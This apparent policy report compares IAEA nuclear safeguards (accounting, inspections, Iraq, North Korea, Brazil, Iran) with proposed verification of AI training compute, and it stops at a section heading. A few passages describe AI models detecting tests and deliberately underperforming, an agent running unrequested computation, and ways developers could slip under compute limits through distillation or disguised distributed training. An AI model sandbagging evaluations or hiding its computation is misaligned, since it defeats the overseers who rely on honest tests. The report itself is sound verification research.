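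Cloud companies already record chip-hours, power use and network traffic for billing. Ansari considers these records usable now, but they do not cover private data centres or customers who divide their work among several providers. Power readings can reveal a large computing site, but cannot by themselves distinguish AI training from weather simulation. Meters built into chips might be more precise. Ansari cites estimates that they would take between 18 months and four years to develop, and another four years to become widespread. Until then, a regulator could compare billing records, power readings and the operator's declared training runs, and investigate when they disagree. As at THORP, it should not assume the cause, because unexplained computation could be a hidden training run, an employee using the company's chips for private work, or an AI agent doing something nobody asked for.

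Model weights fit the balance equation worst, because the original stays in place when a copy is stolen, leaving the MUF at zero. A company can still register every authorised copy and search its own systems for extra ones, whereas a nuclear accountant checks for missing material. The search can't find copies outside the company's network.

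## Verifying what a state declares

A government could order false accounts, so IAEA inspectors check each state's declarations themselves in a roughly yearly cycle. These checks work well for declared material. Their limits became clear in the early 1990s, when Iraq and North Korea were found to have left some of their nuclear work out of their declarations.

### A safeguards year

Suppose a state with a comprehensive safeguards agreement stores 400 cans of plutonium powder in a vault, each containing 2 kg of plutonium. The vault's operator sends its accounts to a national authority, which reports to the IAEA. If cans arrive or leave, the authority has to report the change within 30 days of the end of that month. About once a year the operator counts the whole vault, and the authority sends the IAEA a list of every can. The IAEA also compares different states' reports, because plutonium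 that one country ships to another should appear in the receiving country's accounts.

By then the IAEA has the vault's drawings. States used to send design information about six months before nuclear material arrived, but since 1992 the agency has asked for it as soon as a government decides to build. Inspectors walk through the building to check that the drawings are accurate and to look for a hatch or pipe that would bypass the cameras. They also use the drawings to choose where to take measurements and attach seals.

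During a routine inspection, inspectors compare the operator's books with the state's reports, check the seals and camera recordings, and measure some of the cans. They normally work only at "strategic points" that the agency and the state have agreed on in advance. How often they come depends largely on how quickly a state could turn the material into weapon parts, which is also why the detection goals given earlier are shorter for some materials.

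| Material | IAEA estimate of the time needed to make weapon parts | Goal for detecting a diversion |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium or high enriched uranium | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from pure oxide powder | 1 month |
| Plutonium or high enriched uranium in spent fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low enriched or natural uranium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

For separated plutonium, the IAEA's target time for detecting a loss is longer than the time needed to convert the material into weapon parts, so a government could finish the parts before inspectors noticed. The IAEA relies on the prospect of early discovery to deter governments from trying. Inspectors don't have to measure the cans of plutonium every month, since unbroken seals and continuous camera recordings can cover most of the time between yearly counts.

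Analysts in Vienna then evaluate the state as a whole. Krawec describes three streams of information: what the state reports, what inspectors collect, and everything else, including news, trade data and tips from other governments. The analysts look for contradictions among these streams. If a country with no declared enrichment plant has been buying parts for one, they will want an explanation even if all its declared material is accounted for.

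At the end of each year, the IAEA publishes a conclusion about each state. If the agency suspects a diversion, it first asks the government to explain. The Board of Governors can then find the state in non-compliance and refer the case to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions unless one of its five permanent members vetoes them. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) rates IAEA safeguards as strong on accountability but strained in their ability to correct a state's behaviour. Sanctions can come decades after a violation, if they come at all, and any state may leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty with about 90 days' notice.

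### How many items to check

Four cans together hold 8 kg of plutonium, one significant quantity. If the state has replaced four of the 400 cans with dummies, an inspector has to test 211 at random for a 95% chance of picking at least one dummy.

The state could instead take 10% of the plutonium from each of 40 cans. Then 28 random tests are enough, but the inspector needs an instrument that can detect a 10% shortfall. If the state takes 1% from every can, testing any one can is enough, but only a precise chemical analysis would detect the shortfall. Inspectors therefore test many cans with a quick radiation detector, test fewer with a better one, and send a few samples to a laboratory.

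An AI inspectorate could sample a national list of 1,000,000 chips in the same way. If 10,000 of them are missing, each random check has a 99% chance of picking a chip that is present. The chance that *n* checks all pick chips that are present is 0.99ⁿ, which falls below 5% at 299 checks. If 1,000 chips are missing, the chance is 0.999ⁿ, and the inspectors need 2,995 checks to bring it below 5%.

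| Chips missing from 1,000,000 | Random checks for a 95% chance of finding at least one gap |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | About 300 |
| 3,200 (enough to reach the EU's threshold in about 90 days, on the earlier estimate) | About 935 |
| 1,000 | About 3,000 |

These are small numbers for a national inspection, but inspectors have to pick the chips at random from the whole list. If the chips are spread evenly over 50 data centres, 300 random picks will send inspectors to nearly all of them. If inspectors visit only five sites to save travel, and all the missing chips came from one site, they have a 10% chance of choosing that site, however many chips they check at the five.

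Finding a chip in its rack also doesn't show what the chip is being used for. Belfield describes a proposal in which an auditor sends cryptographic challenges to random chips. A chip that responds too slowly may be in use for an undeclared training run. The auditor learns nothing about the content of the work.

None of these checks would find an undeclared data centre, because inspectors draw their sample from the state's own list. If a government declared a million chips, kept them all in place, and ran another 50,000 in a building it never mentioned, inspectors could check the whole list and find nothing missing.

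### Correct but incomplete: Iraq and North Korea

A declaration is correct if the material is where the state says it is, in the form and quantity stated, and complete if the state has left nothing out. Before 1991, IAEA inspectors concentrated on correctness.

Iraq had a comprehensive safeguards agreement, and inspectors visited its main nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha about twice a year. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council gave inspectors the right to go anywhere in the country. They found that Iraq had been trying to enrich uranium with large electromagnets at Tarmiya, a site it had never declared, and in Tuwaitha buildings that routine inspections did not cover. Inspectors could account for the enriched reactor fuel that Iraq had declared. Iraq's declaration was fairly accurate about what it listed, but it omitted the weapons programme.

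North Korea's safeguards agreement entered into force in April 1992. The government declared about 90 grams of plutonium and said it had separated them once, in 1990, from damaged fuel. Inspectors wiped surfaces in the declared reprocessing plant with cloths and had laboratories analyse the dust. One isotope of plutonium slowly decays into americium, which reprocessing removes, so the amount of americium in a sample shows when someone last purified the plutonium. The samples pointed to several rounds of reprocessing in different years, which was evidence that the declaration was incomplete.

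American satellite images also showed what looked like two hidden waste stores. In February 1993 the IAEA asked for a special inspection, which it can request at an undeclared location if a state's information is inadequate. North Korea refused, and in March announced it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Board referred the case to the Security Council, which in May only called on North Korea to reconsider and cooperate. North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June but left the treaty in 2003.

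North Korea expelled the IAEA's remaining inspectors in 2009. Since then the agency has monitored the country mainly by satellite, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA chief praises US-Saudi nuclear deal despite inspection gaps*. In November 2026, IAEA Director General Rafael Grossi reported that North Korea had built an extension to an enrichment plant at Yongbyon. Analysts can see construction like this in satellite images but can't use them to measure how much uranium is inside.

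### What the Additional Protocol adds

After these two cases, the Board confirmed that the agency should verify that a state's declaration is complete as well as correct. Inspectors could do some of this under existing agreements, for instance by collecting dust samples at declared plants. For the rest they needed new legal powers, which the Board approved in the model Additional Protocol of 1997.

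A state with a Protocol in force has to declare, besides its nuclear material, its uranium mines, research on the fuel cycle, factories that make parts for centrifuges (the machines that enrich uranium), exports of specialised equipment, and every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors can ask to visit these places and to take environmental samples at locations the state hasn't declared. The IAEA took such samples at three undeclared locations in Iran in 2019 and 2020 and found man-made uranium particles at each.

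Under the Protocol, inspectors need a reason to visit and have to give notice. If a state has only a comprehensive agreement, the agency can conclude at most that its declared material remained in peaceful use. If the state also has a Protocol, the agency can draw the wider conclusion that all its nuclear material did. The 2024 results below come from the IAEA and from a breakdown by JAEA, Japan's national nuclear research agency.

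| Agreements in force | States | All material peaceful | Declared material peaceful | No conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive agreement and Additional Protocol | 137 | 75 | 61 | 1 |
| Comprehensive agreement only | 45 | 0 | 31 | 14 |

The 15 states without a conclusion had an old form of agreement, meant for countries with very little nuclear material, that suspends most reporting and inspection. Even a state with a Protocol may wait years for the wider conclusion, because analysts must first be satisfied that it has no hidden programme. Signing a Protocol is voluntary, so the states that cause most concern can decline the most intrusive inspections, as Rost observes.

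### The US-Saudi agreement of 2026

In July 2026 the United States and Saudi Arabia signed an agreement under which American companies could build reactors in the kingdom and perhaps later an enrichment plant. The agreement permits enrichment up to 20% and doesn't require an Additional Protocol, according to the Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-Saudi Agreement for Civil Nuclear Cooperation* (2026). Saudi Arabia has a comprehensive safeguards agreement, and the two governments added a bilateral arrangement on inspections.

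Under that arrangement, Saudi Arabia may enrich uranium and reprocess fuel only at "covered" sites. The Jerusalem Post reports that IAEA inspectors could go to any place on a covered site. They would have to give at least two hours' notice if they were already there and at least 24 hours' notice otherwise. The Additional Protocol sets much the same notice periods. Grossi also said that Saudi Arabia had agreed to further voluntary measures, according to Gulf News' *UN watchdog welcomes safeguards in US-Saudi civilian nuclear agreement*.

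In 1980s Iraq, these terms would have let inspectors into the other buildings at Tuwaitha, but would not have led them to Tarmiya, which was not on any list of sites. The Saudi promise to enrich only at covered sites has the same weakness, because inspectors have no easy way to check that nobody is enriching elsewhere. A state without a Protocol doesn't have to declare a workshop that makes centrifuge parts, because the workshop needs no uranium. The IAEA could request a special inspection, but North Korea refused one in 1993, which is a discouraging precedent.

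Opinions of the deal differ. Grossi called the inspection terms "very satisfactory", but said he would like countries to have Additional Protocols. At the time, he was running for UN Secretary-General and needed the United States not to oppose him. Alexander Bollfrass of the International Institute for Strategic Studies said in AP's *US and Saudi Arabia sign new nuclear agreement* (2026) that Washington was willing, at least in theory, to transfer highly sensitive technology without the oversight one would expect. Marco Rubio, the US Secretary of State, said the United States would make no agreement that risked proliferation.

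Saudi Arabia has long said it could turn to China or Russia instead, as The Straits Times' *US announces nuclear power deal with Saudi Arabia* notes. Washington would have lost influence without the contract, but Saudi Arabia's comprehensive safeguards agreement would have applied whoever built the reactors. The United Arab Emirates gave up enrichment and reprocessing in its 2009 deal with the United States, so stricter terms were possible with at least one neighbour. The IAEA's Board approved the inspection text in November, according to Reuters' *UN nuclear watchdog chief*, while the US-Saudi agreement was still before the US Congress.

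An AI treaty that let inspectors into only registered data centres would have the same gap. Its drafters would have to decide what else states must report, such as chip imports, large power connections and factories that make cooling equipment, and when inspectors may visit an unregistered building.

### Krawec's survey of 24 tools

Krawec examined 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate states and looked for a counterpart to each in AI model development and compute. Krawec then judged how feasible each counterpart would be, based on how hard it is to build, whether it needs cooperation between countries, who would be willing to adopt it, and whether it could start within a year. Krawec takes no position on whether the world needs an IAEA for AI.

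| IAEA tool | AI counterpart | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| Database of open sources | Public database of news, research papers, patents, company announcements and chip shipments | High |
| Voluntary reports by states | Extra disclosures by developers, such as incidents, test results and outside audits | Medium |
| List of all nuclear material at a facility | Confidential list of all hardware at a data centre | Low |

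The IAEA's database of open-source information collects new items twice a day by searching for keywords. Software tags each item by country and facility and estimates its relevance, and analysts then confirm or discard it. Most analysts spend between five minutes and an hour a day on this. Krawec rates the idea of a similar database for AI highly because independent researchers could build one without permission from any company or government.

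Under the voluntary scheme, states report trade that they aren't obliged to report, or report monthly what they are required to report only once a year. Krawec sees an early form of this in the system cards that AI developers publish with new models, which describe capabilities, risks and tests. The rating is medium because a scheme for AI would depend on companies' goodwill, although the threat of legislation may encourage them to take part.

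The ratings are one author's judgement of how easily each tool could be introduced, not how much it would prove. IAEA analysts learn most from open sources when they can compare them with a state's declaration. Without declarations for comparison, an AI database could reveal that a company had contradicted itself, but it would reveal little about a project that everyone involved kept quiet. The tool Krawec rates lowest would supply the missing declarations. Krawec does recommend combining open sources with voluntary disclosures and outside inspections or measurements, and suggests an international research programme on verification before any new treaty body.

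### Does AI have anything to verify?

Some critics doubt that governments would accept AI inspections. In *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence*, Stewart (2023) argued that states act together only once they can define a threat and agree that it is credible. He thought the paths from AI to catastrophe were much less clear than those from nuclear technology.

Even if governments agreed on the threat, inspectors would still need something to measure. Rost points out that nuclear inspectors can count centrifuges, measure isotopes and detect traces of fissile material, but that AI capabilities offer nothing comparable.

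Belfield replies that inspectors can look at what a developer needs to create those capabilities. Training frontier models takes scarce chips in huge, visible data centres that few organisations can afford, so governments could concentrate on the 5 to 10 largest companies. In 2024, he expected that a training run in 2030 could use 10,000 times as much computation as was used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. Such a run would need tens of millions of chips like Nvidia's H100 and about 5 gigawatts of power, as much as the largest nuclear power stations produce.

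Belfield's argument depends on the most capable models needing ever more compute. He acknowledges that it would be much weaker if developers found large gains in efficiency or could spread training over many sites. The free publication of model weights is another difficulty.

As training becomes more efficient, developers can build more capable models within any fixed compute limit. If they halve the compute needed for a given capability every year, a model that takes 3,200 chips today will take 400 in three years. Physics dictates a minimum amount of plutonium for a bomb, but nobody knows of a similar minimum for AI compute. Developers can also stay below a limit by distillation. Ansari cites a scheme in which a company trains a large model, never releases it, and uses it to teach a smaller one that falls under the threshold. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap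 and colleagues, 2025) proposes lowering the threshold whenever a model reaches a known level of performance with less compute than before. That would keep the limit current, but each reduction would cover more developers, including smaller ones. Efficiency gains also help whoever has the most chips, so the leading models may still come from very large sites.

Distributed training could make those sites harder to detect. Start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters, or weights, on computers spread across continents, and one project's sites exchanged updates only every 38 minutes. Ansari also cites a calculation that a developer could disguise the training of BLOOM, a large model from 2022, as 58 separate small jobs. It remains unclear whether such methods can keep up with frontier training. A government that divided a large run among many ordinary-looking buildings would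 be harder to catch by satellite or from power readings, but it would still need the chips. Distributed training therefore strengthens the case for tracking chips from the factory.

Belfield's argument is weakest for models with open weights. Once a developer publishes a model, nobody can recall it, and a government that downloads it skips the initial training, which is the stage inspectors could see. According to Ansari, further training to adapt a model typically takes less than 1% of the original computation. Adapting the model that took 3,200 chips would therefore take at most 32 chips for the same 90 days, too few for any inspectorate to find.

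Inspectors could therefore verify a promise not to train the largest models in secret, at least while chips remain scarce, but not a promise to do without a capability that can already be downloaded. Governments that want the first kind of agreement may not have long to prepare. Ansari assesses 20 hardware-based methods of control and finds that those most useful for a treaty, such as meters inside chips, are the least developed. Physical inspection is ready now. Software that recognises AI training is also ready and is about 95% accurate in data centres that cooperate, but nobody has systematically tested it against operators who disguise their work.

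### Inspectors who are less able than the model

A treaty could limit what a model can do instead of how much compute went into it. That would address the danger more directly and cover small, efficient models, but inspectors would have to judge capability. Rost argues that an inspector can measure plutonium without being as capable as the people who made it, but needs ability comparable to an AI's to judge what the AI can do. Tests can show that a model has a skill but cannot prove that it lacks one. Rost also cites research in which models recognised with up to 80% accuracy that they were being tested. A model that recognises a test could deliberately do badly on it.

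The requirement is probably too strict as a general rule. Checking an answer is often easier than producing it. For example, an inspector can see whether a program has broken into a test computer without knowing how to break in. Inspectors could also use other AI systems, or train the model further to bring out abilities it doesn't show at first. These methods are least reliable when the model is hiding abilities, or when the government under inspection wants the model to fail the tests.

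Nuclear inspectors avoid the equivalent problem because they verify material and plants rather than the skill of a country's physicists. An AI inspectorate would be more reliable if it verified chips and computation in the same way and used capability tests to decide where to set the limits. A high score would then be a reason to tighten a limit, but a state that had exceeded a limit would still be in violation even if the score was low.

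## Letting inspectors in without giving secrets away

An inspector checking a plant for hidden uranium also sees how the plant works and where its guards stand. Governments and companies therefore bargain over what inspectors may look at, who the inspectors are and who will read their notes.

### What inspected states fear

Companies worried about trade secrets before the Non-Proliferation Treaty was finished. In 1967, Japan and the European Community's members without nuclear weapons objected that they would have to accept inspections while the nuclear powers would not. Their firms might lose secrets and working time, while competitors in the nuclear-armed states would not.

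Security managers worry about exposing guard arrangements, because an inspector on the way to a vault passes its doors and alarms. Sanders and colleagues list points where safeguards may conflict with security, including unannounced inspections and inspectors' right to send data freely to their headquarters.

Governments also fear that inspectors will spy on them. In 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used equipment installed for UN weapons inspectors in Iraq to listen to the Iraqi military. Those inspectors belonged to a UN commission separate from the International Atomic Energy Agency, but the episode gave other governments a reason to be wary of all inspectors. A government that expects an attack also worries that a record of where it stores nuclear material could help the attacker choose targets.

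### What the agreements promise

The IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), the model text usually cited as INFCIRC/153, answers many of these fears. The agency must avoid undue interference in a plant's operation and ask for no more information than it needs. Inspectors may not run equipment or give orders to staff. Routine inspections are limited to 50 inspector-days a year for each reactor or sealed store.

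The agency may not publish what it learns or pass it to any state, organisation or person, but it can share specific information with its Board of Governors and with staff who need it for their work. A state can also keep its most sensitive drawings on its own premises and have inspectors study them there.

States can also refuse individual inspectors. The Director General proposes each inspector by name and nationality, and the state has 30 days to accept or refuse. It can also withdraw its consent later. If repeated refusals impede inspections, the Director General can take the matter to the Board. The right to refuse inspectors lets a state keep out suspected spies, but withdrawing consent also lets it remove people who know its programme too well. In 2023 Iran withdrew its consent for several of the agency's most experienced enrichment inspectors.

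The state may send escorts with the inspectors, provided that they do not delay them.

The Additional Protocol (reproduced in James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2026) makes it slightly harder for a state to refuse an inspector. An inspector approved by the Board can work in a state unless that state objects within three months. The Protocol also gives inspectors access to more places, so its drafters added stronger protection for secrets.

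Article 7 provides for managed access, which means inspection under agreed limits that protect secrets but still let inspectors learn what they need to know. A state can request it to stop weapons know-how from spreading, to meet safety or physical protection rules, or to protect commercial information. Staff might cover a machine, switch off screens or lead inspectors along a particular route. But the agency must still be able to give "credible assurance" that the place contains no undeclared nuclear material or activities. The article doesn't appoint anyone to settle disputes over whether a cover hides too much, so the two sides have to negotiate.

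Article 15 requires the agency to have rules for handling confidential information, employment conditions that protect it, and procedures for suspected breaches. The Board approves these rules and reviews them periodically.

The United States obtained much broader protection in its own Protocol. According to the government's analysis of the *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement*, American agencies can invoke a "National Security Exclusion" to keep inspectors away from sensitive activities and information altogether. The exclusion does little damage to nuclear safeguards because the American Protocol contains no disarmament commitments for inspectors to verify. In an AI treaty that bound every party equally, the same clause could exempt the military projects that the other parties most wanted to check.

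### Brazil's centrifuges at Resende

A centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning it as a gas. Each machine raises the share of uranium-235 only slightly, so engineers pipe many together into a cascade. They could make weapons material with the same machines by changing the connections or feeding enriched gas through again. Inspectors therefore need to know how the pipes run and where gas enters and leaves, but they don't need the details a competitor would be more interested in, such as how the bearings work.

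Brazil finished the first part of an enrichment plant at Resende, near Rio de Janeiro, in 2004. When inspectors arrived that April, officials let them monitor the uranium coming and going but hid many of the centrifuge parts, according to the Arms Control Association's *Brazil Permits Greater IAEA Inspection* (2004). Brazil claimed its equipment was up to 30% more efficient than earlier machines, Wagner reported. Instead of a full view, Brazil offered tests of the uranium entering and leaving the plant, and of the surrounding area.

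Squassoni and Fite, in *Brazil as Litmus Test*, attribute Brazil's secrecy about its centrifuges to a design with two magnetic bearings. Brazil reportedly feared that two hours' notice of an inspection would not give it enough time to cover them. The IAEA replied that its inspectors had to see the centrifuges to be sure of detecting any diversion of nuclear material, and that it asked the same of other countries.

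The secrecy raised other suspicions. Brazil had run a covert weapons programme from 1975 until the late 1980s and was now rumoured to be hiding a German or Pakistani design it had obtained secretly. The science minister insisted that the technology was entirely Brazilian.

In October Brazil uncovered the pipes and valves but kept panels over the rest. Inspectors returned in November, and on the 25th the IAEA's Director General, Mohamed ElBaradei, announced an agreement in principle. The Arms Control Association's *Brazil, IAEA Reach Inspection Agreement* (2005) reports his view that the agreement would allow "credible inspections" and protect Brazil's commercial interests.

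Squassoni and Fite describe the apparent terms. Brazil could cover the bearings in the plant's first module, a group of four cascades, but had to redesign the casings in later modules. The IAEA would add seals, cameras or similar measures where gas entered and left the cascades. Brazil inaugurated the plant in May 2006, according to Morrison's *Brazil's Nuclear Ambitions, Past and Present*.

The compromise was possible because Brazil's secret was in the bearings, and inspectors could get most of what they needed from the pipes. It was less satisfactory for other governments, which had to trust the agency's judgement of an arrangement they could not examine in detail. *Brazil's Nuclear Puzzle* (2004), an article in *Science*, warned during the talks that the outcome would set a precedent for Iran.

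### Iran since June 2025

Iran's agreement with the IAEA contains the model agreement's promises on interference and confidentiality, but inspectors have still lost access to the country's enrichment plants. The fullest account of the dispute is *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026), an unofficial Persian text of the agency's November report published by the Iranian news site Tabnak.

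| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 June 2025 | The Board finds Iran in non-compliance over undeclared material and activities. |
| 13–24 June 2025 | Israel attacks Iranian nuclear sites, and the United States bombs three of them on 22 June. The IAEA then withdraws its inspectors for their safety. |
| 2 July 2025 | Iran's president signs a law suspending cooperation. |
| 9 September 2025 | Iran and the IAEA agree in Cairo on procedures for resuming inspections. Iran declares the agreement void on 20 November. |
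| 28 February 2026 | The United States and Israel attack again, and the IAEA halts its verification work. |
| 17 June 2026 | The American and Iranian presidents sign a memorandum that provides for diluting enriched uranium under IAEA supervision. President Trump declares it over on 8 July. |
| 9 September 2026 | The Board refers Iran to the UN Security Council. |
| 13 November 2026 | Director General Rafael Grossi reports that the agency cannot conclude that Iran has diverted no declared material. |

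Inspectors returned to some undamaged sites in 2025, according to Radio Farda's *آژانس*, but Iran kept them out of the bombed ones. By November 2026, they had recent access only to the Bushehr power plant. Hürriyet Daily News (2026) notes that the September referral was the first of its kind for Iran in 20 years.

The agency last had a verified basis for estimating Iran's stock on 13 June 2025, when it estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%. About 264.5 kg of that is uranium-235, or about 10.6 significant quantities of 25 kg each. By the November report, the agency had been unable to check the stock for 17 months, longer than its one-month detection goal.

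The failure to verify Iran's uranium does not show that Iran has built a weapon or moved the uranium to a secret plant, a distinction Libnanews (2026) also makes. Satellite images from early 2026 showed regular traffic around the entrances to the tunnels at Isfahan where Iran had stored the uranium, but not what the vehicles carried. Iran had declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025, and inspectors were due to visit the next day. The attack prevented the visit, and the agency still does not know exactly where the plant is.

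In 2025 Iranian officials said that the agency's reporting had given Israel a pretext to attack, and Iranian media alleged that the agency had passed confidential information to Israel. Grossi answered that inspectors had found no proof of a systematic effort to build a weapon, and that the decision to attack was political. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* (2026) reports that Iran has since accused the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for military strikes. After Washington offered $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear work, Iran said the reward could tempt inspectors to spy. Grossi wrote back that his inspectors would try to protect confidential information.

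Both rounds of strikes followed findings by the agency, but that sequence is not evidence that inspectors supplied targets. The locations of Iran's main enrichment sites had been public for years. Inspectors also knew other details, such as how much uranium was at each site, but public accounts do not establish that the attackers got this information through the inspectors.

A state can still have reason to fear disclosure even if every inspector follows the confidentiality rules. The rules allow the agency to give specific information to its Board, which includes the United States. Restricted reports can also reach the press quickly. Bloomberg had seen the November report by the day the agency circulated it.

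Iran now argues that it need not accept full monitoring while under threat of attack. Grossi says no circumstances allow a state to suspend its safeguards agreement. INFCIRC/153 lets a state limit access in "unusual circumstances", but the state and the agency must then promptly arrange another way for the agency to do its job. The Cairo agreement might have been such an arrangement had it lasted.

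### What an AI inspector would have to see

A data centre operator would have much the same fears as Brazil and Iran. Its secrets include model weights, training methods, customers' data and the layout of its defences. How much an inspector needs to see depends on what the operator or its government has promised.

| Inspector's question | What the inspector has to see | What can stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
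| Are the declared chips here? | The racks, and a response from each sampled chip | Software, customers' data and weights |
| Could the chips carry out one very large training run? | The cables, and the volume of traffic between groups of chips | The content of the traffic |
| Was a past training run the one declared? | Evidence that the records reproduce part of the run | Weights and data, if a sealed computer does the checking |
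| Does the model have a forbidden capability? | The model's answers to tests | Usually the weights and training methods |

AI inspectors could use some nuclear arrangements immediately. They could count chips with an escort while panels hid the rest of the room, or read sensitive records on the company's premises without taking copies. But they could still remember a training technique and describe it to a competitor, whereas a nuclear inspector who glimpses a centrifuge bearing still can't build one. An AI inspectorate would therefore need strict rules on where its staff could work after leaving. Companies would also want to refuse inspectors with ties to competitors, but few people understand frontier training well enough to inspect it, and most of them have worked for a competitor.

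Notice periods would also have to change. Two hours' notice was reportedly too short for Brazil to cover its bearings, but it is long enough to stop a training run and move the files, so inspectors would need instruments that keep recording between visits.

### Methods that reveal only the answer

Between 1996 and 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on an instrument to check plutonium from weapons without revealing its classified properties. A detector measured a closed container, a computer compared the readings with agreed thresholds, and the inspector saw only a red or green light.

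Both sides had to trust the box, but the owner feared it would leak the readings and the inspector feared it would show a green light whatever the container held. One remedy is to build several identical boxes, choose one at random for the measurement and take the others apart to check them. The three parties built prototypes but never put the system into service.

A sealed instrument for AI could sit on the network links between halls of chips and report only whether traffic exceeded a limit. Suppose a developer trains a model with a trillion weights across several halls, and the halls exchange two bytes per weight after every step. If traffic stayed within a limit of 1 gigabit a second, each exchange would take about 4.4 hours, so 100,000 steps would take about 50 years.

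Developers can get around a generous bandwidth limit. If they exchange updates only every 500 steps and compress them to a quarter of the size, all the exchanges together take nine days. Lowering the limit to 10 megabits a second increases that time to two and a half years, and still leaves room for roughly 300,000 tokens a second of ordinary service. But the limit has no effect on training within one hall, so each hall would have to hold too few chips for a forbidden training run. Network meters are ordinary equipment, but there is not yet a sealed version that rival governments both trust, and such meters still need to be tested against operators who try to defeat them.

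Secure hardware could protect both the model and the inspector's questions. Some AI chips already have a mode that encrypts data in use and signs a statement of which software is running. A developer could load encrypted weights, the inspector could load secret test questions, and the hardware would release only the score. This is feasible on equipment now on sale, as long as neither party attacks the hardware.

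That condition is hard to meet when the party being inspected controls the site. In 2025 academic researchers with physical access to the machines used equipment that cost less than $1,000 to extract signing keys from protected server processors. The manufacturer's nationality matters too. The same year, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in a chip made for the Chinese market, which Nvidia denied. China would be unlikely to accept a result signed only by an American chip, and the United States would have the same objection to a Chinese one.

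Cryptographic proofs require less trust in the hardware. The simplest is a commitment, in which the developer computes a short digital fingerprint of the weights or training records and gives it to the inspector. If anyone later alters the files, the fingerprint no longer matches. Companies can do this today at almost no cost, but a matching fingerprint only proves that the files are unchanged, not that they were genuine to begin with.

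Yonadav Shavit proposed a stronger check in 2023. Chips would occasionally record a fingerprint of the weights they were training, and the developer would keep a full record of the training run. Inspectors would collect fingerprints from a random sample of chips. A computer trusted by both sides would then repeat parts of the run and check whether the results matched the fingerprints, so the inspectors would not need to see the weights. The method remains a proposal because it requires changes to the chips' software, protection against tampering and a neutral place to repeat the training.

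A zero-knowledge proof goes furthest in protecting secrets, because it lets the developer prove mathematically that a computation gave a certain result without revealing the inputs. In 2024 researchers needed up to 15 minutes to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion weights, which an ordinary chip completes in well under a second. Proving a whole frontier training run is far beyond current methods. Even a perfect proof would cover only the computation the developer chose to present, so inspectors would still have to account for all the chips.

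### What Iran means for an "IAEA for AI"

Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy adviser, supports an international AI inspectorate and thinks chips would be easier to monitor than nuclear material because so few companies make the most advanced ones. But in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, he argues that access and credibility are not enough. He believes the IAEA largely had both in Iran, which was bombed anyway.

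Part of the difficulty is what Brundage calls the "last mile". Inspectors could measure large-scale enrichment, but they could not easily tell whether Iran's leaders had decided to build a weapon, and the American and Israeli governments apparently disagreed about whether they had. An AI inspectorate might track the ten largest data centres and still miss a company's decision to disable a safety feature that was slowing its research. Brundage also notes that the 2015 nuclear deal aimed to keep Iran about a year away from a weapon, which left time to negotiate. A dangerous change to an AI system might take hours or minutes, though he stresses that nobody knows yet. He suggests that trustworthy AI auditors might eventually help inspectors keep up.

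His confidence in the IAEA's credibility needs a qualification. Most outside governments accept the agency's main findings on Iran, but Iran does not accept that the process is neutral, and Iran decides whether inspectors get in. Sealed instruments and cryptographic proofs would not solve that problem, because an enemy could use even a bare list of data centres to choose targets.

India and Pakistan addressed this fear in a 1988 agreement not to attack each other's nuclear installations. Since 1992 they have exchanged lists of those installations every January. An AI treaty could include the same promise for the data centres on its register. The promise would have to bind the states most able to carry out an attack, including any on the inspectorate's board.

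## Reporting accidents and reporting malicious acts

Governments report reactor accidents to other countries through fast, largely public channels. They report thefts of nuclear material through a separate channel that is voluntary, slower and mostly closed to the public. New AI laws mostly use one channel for both accidents and attacks.

### Warning other countries about an accident

The Soviet Union did not warn its neighbours about Chernobyl. On 28 April 1986, two days after the explosion, monitors at a Swedish power station detected the fallout, and Moscow announced the accident that evening. States adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident five months later.

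Under the convention, if an accident may send radioactive material across a border in amounts that matter for another country's safety, the state must "forthwith" notify the IAEA and the countries that may be affected. The notice must give the time, place and nature of the accident. The state then sends further details as it learns them, including the "assumed or established" cause. Every party names a contact point that can receive a warning at any hour. The convention sets no deadline in hours and no penalty for late notice.

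The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES), introduced in 1990, is used to tell the public how serious an event was. Each level is roughly ten times as severe as the one below.

| Level | Name | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | Major accident | Chernobyl, 1986; Fukushima Daiichi, 2011 |
| 6 | Serious accident | Kyshtym, Soviet Union, 1957 |
| 5 | Accident with wider consequences | Three Mile Island, 1979 |
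| 4 | Accident with local consequences | Tokaimura, Japan, 1999 |
| 3 | Serious incident | The THORP leak, 2005 |
| 2 | Incident | Failure of backup power at Forsmark, Sweden, 2006 |
| 1 | Anomaly | Minor faults in safety equipment |

The country where the event happened chooses the rating. It should tell the IAEA about any event at level 2 or above, and about lesser events that attract international attention, ideally within 24 hours. First ratings can be badly wrong. Japan rated Fukushima level 4 on 12 March 2011, level 5 six days later and level 7 a month after the accident.

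According to the INES manual, the scale covers only the safety aspects of an event, and countries should not use it to rate security-related events or malicious acts meant to expose people to radiation. But the manual includes the loss or theft of radioactive sources. In 1987 scavengers in Goiânia, Brazil, took a caesium source from an abandoned clinic and broke it open, and four people died. Because the scavengers did not know what they had taken, the theft counted as a safety event, and the accident is rated level 5.

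Because engineers need more detail than a number, regulators also send accounts of faults and near misses to the International Reporting System for Operating Experience, which the IAEA runs with the Nuclear Energy Agency, a body of mainly richer countries. Regulators and plant operators in the participating countries can read the full reports, and the public gets periodic summaries.

### Reporting lost and stolen material

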